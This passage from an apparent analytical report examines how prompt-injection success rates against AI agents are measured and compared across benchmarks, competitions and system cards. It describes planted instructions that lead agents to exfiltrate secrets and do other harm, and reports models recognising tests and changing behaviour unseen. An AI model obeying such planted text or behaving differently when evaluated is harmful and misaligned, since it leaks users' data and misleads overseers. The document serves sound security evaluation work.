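Reports also have to state the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the higher rate, a prompt counted as broken if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the lower rate was based on a single response per prompt. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The team also gave an older Llama model unmodified harmful requests, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that made the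 model's answers highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different way of judging success.

### What zero successes mean

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If a share $r$ of all relevant scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of $n$ scenarios would contain no vulnerable ones with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the true share:

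$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, which screens incoming content and blocks dangerous tool calls. With $n = 129$, this gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which the same kind of attacker would succeed within ten attempts. The calculation should count scenarios rather than all 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23%, because the ten attempts at each scenario share the same task and environment. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 scenarios without a success.

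The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, but Anthropic selected them. The attacks came from professional testers, so they may be harder to resist than typical attacks, but the set could still leave out a technique that works. The 2.3% therefore reflects the limits of what a sample of 129 can rule out, and the risk to real users could be higher or lower.

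The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws too strong a conclusion from the 0% attack success rate, which applies to the model with auto mode on. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model reasoned before acting and in 15 when it didn't.

### Agents that fail to complete the theft

An agent can look safe because it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that an agent may "resist" some WASP attacks only because following them is too much work. In *ANGLER* (2026), another test of web agents, agents engaged with planted pop-ups 52.4% of the time, but the attacker's goal was complete at the end of only 17.1% of runs. Some agents may have noticed the attack partway through, and others may have been unable to finish the attacker's task.

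A tester can separate these explanations by asking the agent, as its user, to carry out the attacker's task openly in the closed environment. If the agent can't send a file when its user asks, its failure to send one for an attacker is little evidence that it is secure. A low task success rate without attacks is another warning sign. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a detector that reduced attack success to zero on a set of conversational tasks, but it also cut the agent's success rate on those tasks without attacks from 51.7% to 6.9%.

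An agent that keeps asking for clarification can also produce a misleading success rate of zero. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default system prompt, but the researchers saw in the records that the agent often put off financial requests that lacked details. They then told the agent it had enough information and shouldn't ask questions. A company whose system prompt contains a similar instruction should keep it in place when testing.

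### Mistakes in counting successes

The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, also makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the first model, but catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the second. Miscounted failures matter most when successful attacks are rare. With a true rate of 0.2%, a judge that miscounts just 1% of failures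 would give a measured rate of about 1.2%. The tester should check a sample of successes and failures by hand for each model separately.

A log entry containing a unique dummy secret is much harder to misjudge than a conversation. But exact matching can miss a leak in an unexpected form. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined five benchmarks and found that four rely mainly on this kind of rigid check.

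Some tests' success rates include attacks that leak no data. *Render Before Reading* reports a strict rate for completed attacks and a relaxed rate that also includes attempted calls with wrong or missing details. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any attack that diverts the agent from the user's task. These broader counts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they overstate how much data would leak. If a firewall blocks a request containing the secret, the tester should record both that the model failed and that the product stopped the leak.

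Other rules for counting a successful attack understate the danger. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, about 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action. The published rate was 8.5%, because only about half of those attempts also met the rules for the agent's answer, such as hiding the attack from the user. For a company worried about stolen data, the 16% matters more, because the data is gone whether or not the user notices.

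Bugs in the test can matter even more. Agent Security Bench, a public set of tests, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted their use as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step, the success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, they found that planted text had replaced the amounts on a bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the task was impossible even for an agent that ignored the attack. Reading a few complete runs from every scenario would expose both problems.

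### Unfair comparisons between models

Published comparisons often mix bare models with protected products. Anthropic tested its own models on the Gray Swan attacks without additional safeguards, but it reached competitors' models through public services that may include some. Any such safeguards would tend to favour the competitors, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead. In other comparisons, a difference in safeguards could determine the ranking. When Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4% with improved safeguards.

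A tester should compare bare models with bare models and products with products. Recording the exact model identifiers and access dates also helps, because a provider can change a hosted service without notice. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) records both in its comparison of 13 models.

Old attacks tend to make new models look safer than they are, because developers may have trained against them. A low success rate on the fixed set and a much higher one on fresh attacks, as CAISI found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a sign of this. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against robust models often work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A set collected from weak models will therefore also make a strong one look safer than it is. A model can look less safe than it is if some of the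 attacks were developed against it, and Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable for this reason.

The way an attack reaches the agent can also change the result. In *ANGLER*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged with pop-ups and three similar kinds of attack at most 5.4% of the time. But the attacks that *ANGLER* labels direct prompt injection succeeded about a third of the time against both.

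### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested, and test data can contain obvious clues. For example, WASP's planted bug reports were titled "A note from a gentleman thief" until *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* replaced that title with ones that matched the reports. Noticing the test could raise or lower the success rate. A model might be more careful because it expects to be graded, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may also comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake.

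Sometimes the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named two evaluation organisations, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning. It also reports that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and changed its behaviour without writing anything about them, which researchers discovered only by examining the model's internal activity. Opus 5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested less often than three other recent Anthropic models, but analysis of its internal activity still found cases where it was aware of a grader and didn't mention it.

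Developers may find evaluation awareness hard to train away. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which this awareness still increased after researchers removed examples of it from an early stage.

*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* analysed 32,000 runs of six models and found that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of testing in the model's reasoning did. These findings are correlations and concern refusals rather than planted instructions, but they suggest a check for testers. A tester can run the same attacks in two versions of the environment, one with placeholder names and obvious sample data and the other with realistic suppliers, files and correspondence. If the success rates differ clearly, signs that the environment is a test are probably affecting the result, and the realistic version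 is the better guide. If the rates match, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

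## What fixed attack sets show across models

Rall and colleagues' Project Alpha test is the public experiment closest to the purchasing assistant. They ran the same attacks against 28 models, so differences in the attacks can't explain differences in the models' scores. Scores can still differ for reasons other than resistance, such as how well a model uses tools. Other teams have run fixed attack sets with different tasks, data and scoring rules, and a finding that holds across these experiments deserves more trust than any single score.

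### One planted page and 28 models

The user asked the agent to summarise a blog post based on a snippet of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence. As in the attack on the purchasing assistant, the hidden text was an instruction to look up a secret in an internal knowledge base and send it out in a web address.

The team wrapped that instruction in 89 templates, including several jailbreak texts that had been public since at least 2023. Software made 11 altered versions of each template, for example by rewording or encoding it. Including the originals, there were 1,068 attacks, and the team ran each one once against each model. Every attack had its own address on the team's server, so the team could tell from the server's log which ones had worked.

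| Developer | Success rate of each model |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 72.4%; Grok Code Fast 1: 8.2%; Grok 3 Mini: 4.5% |
| Inception | Mercury: 29.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B: 28.3%; Qwen3-32B: 8.2%; Qwen2.5-72B: 5.2% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 14.8%; Llama 4 Maverick: 10.1%; Llama 3.3 70B: 5.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 6.0%; Claude Sonnet 4: 0.0% |
| Nous Research | Hermes 4 70B: 6.0%; Hermes 4 405B: 0.1% |
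| Z.ai | GLM-4-32B: 4.2% |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 1.9%; V3: 1.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 1.4%; 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.3%; 2.0 Flash: 0.2%; 2.0 Flash-Lite: 0.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano: 1.2%; gpt-oss-20b: 1.0%; gpt-oss-120b: 0.0%; GPT-5 nano: 0.0% |
| Mistral | Small 3.2: 0.7% |
| Amazon | Nova Micro: 0.0%; Nova Lite: 0.0% |

*Share of 1,068 attacks that delivered the secret to the team's server.*

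Grok 4 accounts for about a third of the successful attacks. More than half of the models scored below 2%, and six never leaked the secret. All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, so none of these scores applies to a current flagship model.

The most successful attacks were the unaltered templates and one variant that barely changed the text, which each succeeded in more than 12% of runs across all models. Success fell as the alterations grew, probably because a model has to recover an instruction before it can follow it. No model decoded the most extreme encoding. This agent had no filter, but disguising the text can still help an attacker who has to get past one.

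The best template, in its plain form, worked against about 30% of the models on the first try. Several of the top 20 templates were old, well-documented jailbreaks that an attacker could have reused.

### Resistance or failed tool use

Some models may have scored low only because they couldn't complete the theft. Rall and colleagues didn't report how often each model could carry out the same steps when a user openly asked for them.

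*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal as an ordinary user request to check whether the agent can achieve it at all. The same check would make scores from *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) easier to interpret. That paper counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's target text appears in the details of an action, such as sending an email.

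gpt-oss-20b scored only 1.0% on Rall and colleagues' planted page, but *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* reports that AgentDojo attacks placed in tool results succeeded against it 42% of the time. The model can evidently carry out an attacker's task, so a general difficulty with using tools probably doesn't explain its low score. The jailbreak templates on the planted page may have been easier for it to recognise, or it may have had trouble with the agent software in that test. Failed tool use remains a plausible explanation for very small models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, but is unlikely for Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model.

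Running each attack once gives a usable average for each model. Chance alone would move a 5% score by about 1.3 percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because 12 variants share each template. The order of the models scoring between 4% and 6% is therefore not meaningful.

A single run gives much less information about a particular text. The secret leaked in 11 of gpt-oss-20b's runs, which could mean that 11 texts work every time or that 110 work one time in ten. With one of the less reliable texts, an attacker would need 20 tries for an 88% chance of success. The six scores of zero are also limited evidence, because every run used the same page, secret and user request.

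### Provider, size and architecture

Rall and colleagues conclude that attacks generally succeed at similar rates against models from the same provider, and that provider safeguards matter more than model size. Their table only partly supports this. The ten models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon all had attack success rates of 1.4% or less, but none was its company's strongest model, so weak tool use could partly explain their low rates. xAI is considered the most vulnerable provider almost entirely because of Grok 4. xAI's other two models had lower rates than both Llama 4 models. Anthropic's two models also differ considerably from each other, as do Nous Research's two.

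They attribute OpenAI's results to its training on an instruction hierarchy. That training may well have helped, but it can't fully explain the results, given how the same gpt-oss-20b did on AgentDojo.

Rall and colleagues found no clear correlation between success rate and number of parameters. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model leaked more, with Qwen3-235B leaking more than three times as often as Qwen3-32B. In the Hermes 4 family, the larger model leaked less. The 405-billion-parameter version leaked once in 1,068 runs, and the 70-billion-parameter version about 64 times. Parameter count is also only a rough measure of ability, and the researchers had it for only some of the models.

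The data permit even less on architecture. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a selected part of them. A diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and then refines the draft over several passes. Rall and colleagues didn't record these differences, but developers have published the designs of at least 15 of the 28 models:

| Architecture | Models | Range of success rates |
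|---|---|---|
| Dense | 7 | 0.1% to 8.2% |
| Mixture of experts | 7 | 0.0% to 28.3% |
| Diffusion | 1 (Mercury) | 29.1% |

The first two ranges overlap almost completely, and models from Alibaba and Meta account for the high end of the second. Mercury's score could equally reflect diffusion or how Inception trained the model. A fair comparison would need models with different architectures but the same size and safety training, which this set doesn't include.

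### InjecAgent

*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for indirect injection against tool-using agents. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. Of the 62 instructions, 32 are to retrieve private data and email it out, and the other 30 are to do direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door. The researchers give the agent a tool result that already contains the instruction and check what it does next, without having it work through a whole task.

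The tests included a plain and a reinforced version of every case. The reinforced version added a standard demand that the agent obey. Some agents relied only on a description in the prompt to call tools, while others had been trained on examples of tool calls.

| Agent | Plain | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude 2, prompted | 11.4% | 3.4% |
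| GPT-4, trained on tool calls | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, trained on tool calls | 3.8% | 8.4% |

*Share of valid runs in which the attack succeeded.*

The stock demand doubled the attack's success rate against prompted GPT-4 but cut it by more than two thirds against Claude 2. It may have made the attack easier for Claude 2 to recognise, which is one reason comparing models on a single wording can be misleading.

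In the data theft cases, the prompted GPT-4 agent retrieved the private data 32.7% of the time, and once it had the data, it sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time. Both agents trained on tool calls sent the data every time they retrieved it. Because these agents almost never stopped after retrieving the data, a control on outgoing messages has to work without relying on the model.

Zhan and colleagues accounted for failed tool use in two ways. They manually fixed the attacker instructions drafted by GPT-4 that lacked details the tool needed, which were about 30% of the total. They also excluded unusable outputs from the success rate, which removed at least half of the runs for 11 of the 30 agents.

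InjecAgent is now a weak test of a well-trained model. A SecAlign model can have an attack success rate near zero on it and still be vulnerable to persistent human attackers, as the Gray Swan competition showed.

### AgentDojo from 2024 to 2026

AgentDojo, also from 2024, has the agent carry out the whole task. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. The agent reads and changes data in these environments, and a program then checks whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were each met. AgentDojo started with 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack, and later versions have more than 900 pairings.

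In *AgentDojo*, the best 2024 agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. The paper suggests this is because weaker models often fall for the instruction but then fail at the attacker's task. *AgentDojo* puts the attack success rate against the best agents below 25%, but its detailed results show rates of up to 47.7% for GPT-4o, one of those agents. A single AgentDojo score from that year is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the model and the attack.

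Attack success depended as much on the task as on the model. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workspace, where the attacker controls a large share of what the agent reads. One travel task never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two.

The newest broad set of AgentDojo scores comes from *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, which placed the same text in either a tool's result or its description and changed nothing else.

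| Model | In a tool result | In a tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 5% |
| Mistral Small | 32% | 34% |
| Ministral 3B | 17% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 75% |
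| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29% |

*Attack success rate, averaged over the four environments.*

GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool results but followed the same text 29% of the time when it was in a tool description. Moving the attacks to tool descriptions also took Gemini 3 Flash from second safest to most vulnerable, and reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. A company that chose a model by its tool-result scores alone could easily pick the wrong one for an agent that uses other people's tools.

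For the purchasing assistant, the first column is more relevant, since a stranger with a website can't edit its tool descriptions. A company that installs tools from outside suppliers needs both columns. The place where a model was weaker stayed the same from one environment to the next in 77% of cases, so testing both places in one kind of task gives a fair idea of what to expect in another. The experiment used one main family of attack texts, so the percentages could change a lot with different wording.

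The three Mistral models fit the 2024 explanation, because attacks succeed more often on the larger models in both columns. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are much newer than GPT-4o and far harder to attack through tool results. Greater ability makes an agent better at carrying out the attacker's task, but training can outweigh that effect.

AgentDojo's standard attack texts date from 2024, and NIST recommends that testers keep expanding shared sets of this kind.

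### Harder tasks, higher rates

Recent benchmarks use longer and more realistic office tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) combines 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tests 19 models in 41,824 runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks worked, and greater capability alone did not make a model robust. Models rarely refused explicitly, so a log of refusals would miss most attacks, including many that fail.

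Two security companies report worse results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models in 147 business scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses attacks modelled on real ones in tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, a current Google model.

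Both companies work in AI security and stand to benefit from a high failure rate. They also chose the scenarios, so "most" isn't an estimate of the share of ordinary business tasks that an attacker could hijack. Their results are still evidence that a low score on an older attack set doesn't necessarily carry over to new tasks.

### Which data models hand over

Most of these sets mix data theft with other kinds of harm. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) looked only at theft in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. They tested six models on 16 user tasks in AgentDojo's bank. The planted instructions asked the agent to email out personal data it had already seen during its work, so it didn't have to search for anything.

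About 20% of the attacks succeeded against most models, and 40% against Llama 4. The attacks also lowered most models' completion rates on the user's own tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. Part of that drop comes from the successful thefts themselves, because AgentDojo gives no credit for a task with harmful side effects.

Attack success depended heavily on the kind of data requested. A request for a password alone failed every time on every model except Llama 4. A request that left passwords out succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4. When the planted text asked for a password and one other item, models often sent the other item but withheld the password. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 leaked the password in that version, in three and two of 16 runs (18.75% and 12.5%), a difference too small to rank them. Adding the second item raised the number of models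 that leaked the password from one to two.

Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training explains the models' caution about passwords. *AgentDojo* also found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out a login code.

In an extended test of 48 tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 15% of the time on average. They worked best when the user's own request involved account details or authorisation, and less well when it involved payments. Looking up personal data for a user resembles stealing it, so the planted instruction fits into the agent's work. The same applies to the purchasing assistant, which routinely searches internal documents.

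The caution about passwords seems to depend on how suspicious the request looks. In 2026, a developer building software to supervise agents asked 30 models from nine companies to summarise a financial report that contained an access key and an instruction to forward the key to an outside address. In one version, the wording around the key made an attempted theft obvious, and 37% of the models leaked it. In the other, forwarding the key looked like a routine compliance step, and 73% leaked it. Of the 27 models with results for both versions, ten leaked the key only in the routine-looking version, and one leaked it only in the obvious version.

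That experiment is better evidence about the effect of wording than about data theft. It appears to rest on one answer per model and version, though a ten-to-one split would be unusual by chance. The key and the instruction were in the same passage, so whoever planted that passage would already have known the key. The scoring also counted cases where the key appeared only in the summary for the user. The developer's own product is a version of the remedy the write-up recommends.

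The data that Rall and colleagues' attacks targeted was plainly labelled as a secret, which may have made some models more likely to protect it. Real project budgets, customer lists and supplier quotes carry no such label, so a company should assume that its model will protect them less well than a password, even if the company would pay far more to keep them private.

### The software around the model

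The same model can also behave differently in different agents. In *AGENT-FENCE*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) put one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, into eight agent designs and gave all of them the same 91 research questions. They then applied 14 kinds of attack over several turns of conversation. The average share of runs with a security break ranged from 29% for LangGraph, which keeps the agent's steps in a fixed structure, to 51% for AutoGPT, which gives the agent much more freedom.

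A security break here means any violation of the agent's limits, such as using a forbidden tool, storing an attacker's instruction in memory or giving a wrong answer because of planted text. Very little of this is data theft, and the most successful kind of attack ran up the user's bill. So the experiment supports the general claim that an agent's design affects its security, but it doesn't show that moving from AutoGPT to LangGraph would nearly halve leaks.

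Puppala and colleagues also report two results that contradict each other. They found that direct prompt injection caused breaks in fewer than 20% of runs on average, but they mark all eight designs as exposed to it, which their own rule reserves for rates of at least 30%. Their overall ranking may still be sound, because it held up in a partial repeat with a second model.

The most practical finding is that switching off long-term memory in two of the agent designs reduced breaks caused by planted documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. An agent that starts each task with a clean memory gives an attacker less time to manipulate it.

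The gap Zhan and colleagues found between attack success rates for prompted GPT-4 (23.6%) and GPT-4 trained on tool calls (6.6%) also suggests this, although training changes the model as well as the agent. To separate these causes, a tester has to change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) does this using a method drawn from a 14-model study, and also adapts the attacks.

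### Where the studies agree and disagree

| | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Models from one company can differ widely. xAI's ranged from 4.5% to 72.4% with Rall and colleagues. In the 30-model test, three of Anthropic's six models withheld the key both times. | OpenAI's models scored at most 1.2% with Rall and colleagues. On AgentDojo's tool results, GPT-4.1 scored 55% and GPT-5.4 scored 0%. |
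| Size and ability | Neither protects a model by itself, according to Rall and colleagues, *INFUSE* and Dziemian and colleagues. | Stronger models were easier to attack in *AgentDojo*, and larger Mistral models were in 2026. The larger Hermes 4 model was much harder to attack. |
| Type of data | Models guard passwords and login codes better than other personal data, as Alizadeh and colleagues and *AgentDojo* found. | In the 30-model test, 73% of models leaked an access key when the request looked routine. |
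| Agent design | Results change with the software around the model, as Puppala and colleagues found, and with the place where the text enters, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* found. | The riskier place differs between models, and no study here compares designs by how much data they leak. |

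## What persistent attackers achieve against current models

An attacker who sees one attack fail can try something else, which a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure. The largest public record of people adapting in this way comes from a competition that the company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

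### How the competition worked

Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an agent's work. The user had asked for something ordinary, the agent had called its tools, and the latest result contained a gap that a participant could fill with their own text. After each attempt, the participant saw the agent's response and could revise the text. The agent had only one turn to respond, but could make several tool calls in that turn.

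The agent had tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance in 18 scenarios, worked on a software project in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in the other eight. The team kept each harmful action close to the agent's existing task so that it wouldn't look obviously out of place. Participants had to get agents to steal data in some scenarios and do other harm in the rest, such as planting a backdoor in code, opening a garage door or hiding an urgent email. The results therefore measure hijacking in general, and the rate for data theft alone could be higher or lower.

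An attack usually had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the target action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the answer concealed the attack. The answer had to score above 7 on each criterion. Seven scenarios used only the check on actions, and two used only the check on the answer.

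### Success by model and setting

Participants tried each attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 3.2% because they divide the successes by all attempts, including drafts that had plainly failed.

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, and for Anthropic's models it was 1.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5). OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had much lower rates than most of the others.

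Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (four others were a warm-up), although the attack success rate was only 0.5%. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 325 per scenario. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For a company facing one determined attacker, the share of scenarios broken matters more than the success rate, because an attacker who wants a particular file needs only one success.

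On every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. This is only limited evidence that the models' weaknesses are endless, because the team removed only exact duplicates, and a participant could change a few words in a working text and score again. The simulated-world text described earlier accounts for 63 near-identical successes.

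| Setting | Scenarios | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

The purchasing assistant belongs in the first row. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their conversations came from real coding sessions and may have resembled the models' safety training. But the three rows don't cover the same models, because DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign model can't read images and so couldn't be tested on computer use.

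The averages also combine very different rates. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. This contradicts the paper's statement that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in tool use.

The team calls its results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the exact tool call they need. "Upper bound" is a little too strong, because the rule about concealment lowered the success rates. The participants also varied widely in skill, and a few produced a disproportionate share of the successes.

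### Why attacks on strong models work elsewhere

The team then tested whether attacks transfer, meaning whether they work on a model other than the one they were developed against. It took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for any combination of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two additional ones. Overall, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

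| Attacks that had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5; above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5; 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The rates in the first row are very high, given that attacks often failed when the team repeated them on the same model. But the set had only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, so chance could move each of those percentages by up to about 15 points.

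Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. Many models would share this weakness because their developers train them in similar ways. Attacks on weak models, in their view, rely on simpler tricks that well-trained models have learned to resist.

The same pattern could also come from selection. Opus 4.5 failed in only about a third of the scenarios, so all the attacks that beat it come from that third. Suppose all attacks are equally good and only the scenarios differ. In an easy scenario, any attack works 60% of the time on a weak model and 10% of the time on a strong one. In a hard scenario, any attack works 20% of the time on the weak model and never on the strong one.

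Every attack that beats the strong model then comes from the easy scenario, and 60% of them work on the weak model. The attacks that beat the weak model come from both scenarios, in about equal numbers because of the limit of nine, and they work on the strong model 5% of the time. Attacks appear to transfer from the strong model to the weak one 12 times as well as in the other direction, although no attack is better than any other.

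The attackers' skill may add to this effect. Opus 4.5 was harder to attack, so a text that succeeded against it was probably better written than average and should work more often against any model. Participants could also reuse a text that had worked on one model against another, which the team acknowledges may have inflated the transfer rates.

Comparing attacks within the same scenario would remove the effect of scenario difficulty. If attacks on Opus 4.5 still transferred best, the next step would be to test whether they kept that advantage in new scenarios. The simulated-world text worked on most of the models, which is some evidence for a shared weakness. But selection can explain much of the table without a shared weakness, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

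Under either explanation, an attacker who has beaten a very resistant model has a good chance of beating a cheaper one on the first try, but practising on a weak model does little to prepare an attacker for a strong one.

### Capability and resistance

Dziemian and colleagues also compared each model's attack success rate in the competition with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, as a measure of general ability. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that success rates fell in a straight line as scores rose. The p-value was 0.3, so if the two were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

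That doesn't rule out a link, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 (strongly negative) to about 0.29 (weakly positive). The team thinks the developer and its training methods matter more, which fits the results of the fixed tests. It also noted that among Anthropic's models, the most capable was the most resistant and the least capable was the least resistant, but that order didn't hold in Anthropic's later results.

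### Anthropic's results through 2026

Anthropic publishes its own test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in up to 78.6% of scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface. In the July card for Opus 5, it reported that an attacker with the same number of attempts succeeded in one of 14 such scenarios (about 7%). The drop is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement, but its exact size is uncertain because the attacking program and settings may have changed between the two cards.

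Progress in between was less even. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents. But Mythos 5 had the best result of any model up to then on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions.

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 uses a version of that benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks because they worked on many models. The benchmark covers data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unwanted payments.

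| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

*Chance that at least one attack succeeds, averaged over scenarios.*

Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in graphical interfaces, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

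Between July and September, the attack success rate Anthropic reported for Opus 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.4% for one attempt and from 2.0% to 4.8% for 15 attempts. The September version of the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which are the most likely reason for the increase. A low score on one version of this benchmark is therefore a poor guide to a model's score on the next, even when the same company runs both.

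Fable 5.1's score also partly reflects the older Opus 4.8, which handles requests that a safety classifier suspects involve dangerous biology or hacking. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and about half of its coding runs. Anthropic found no sign that this distorted the result, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. But with only five successes in total, the true rate could easily be half or double the reported one.

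#### The attacker that adapts

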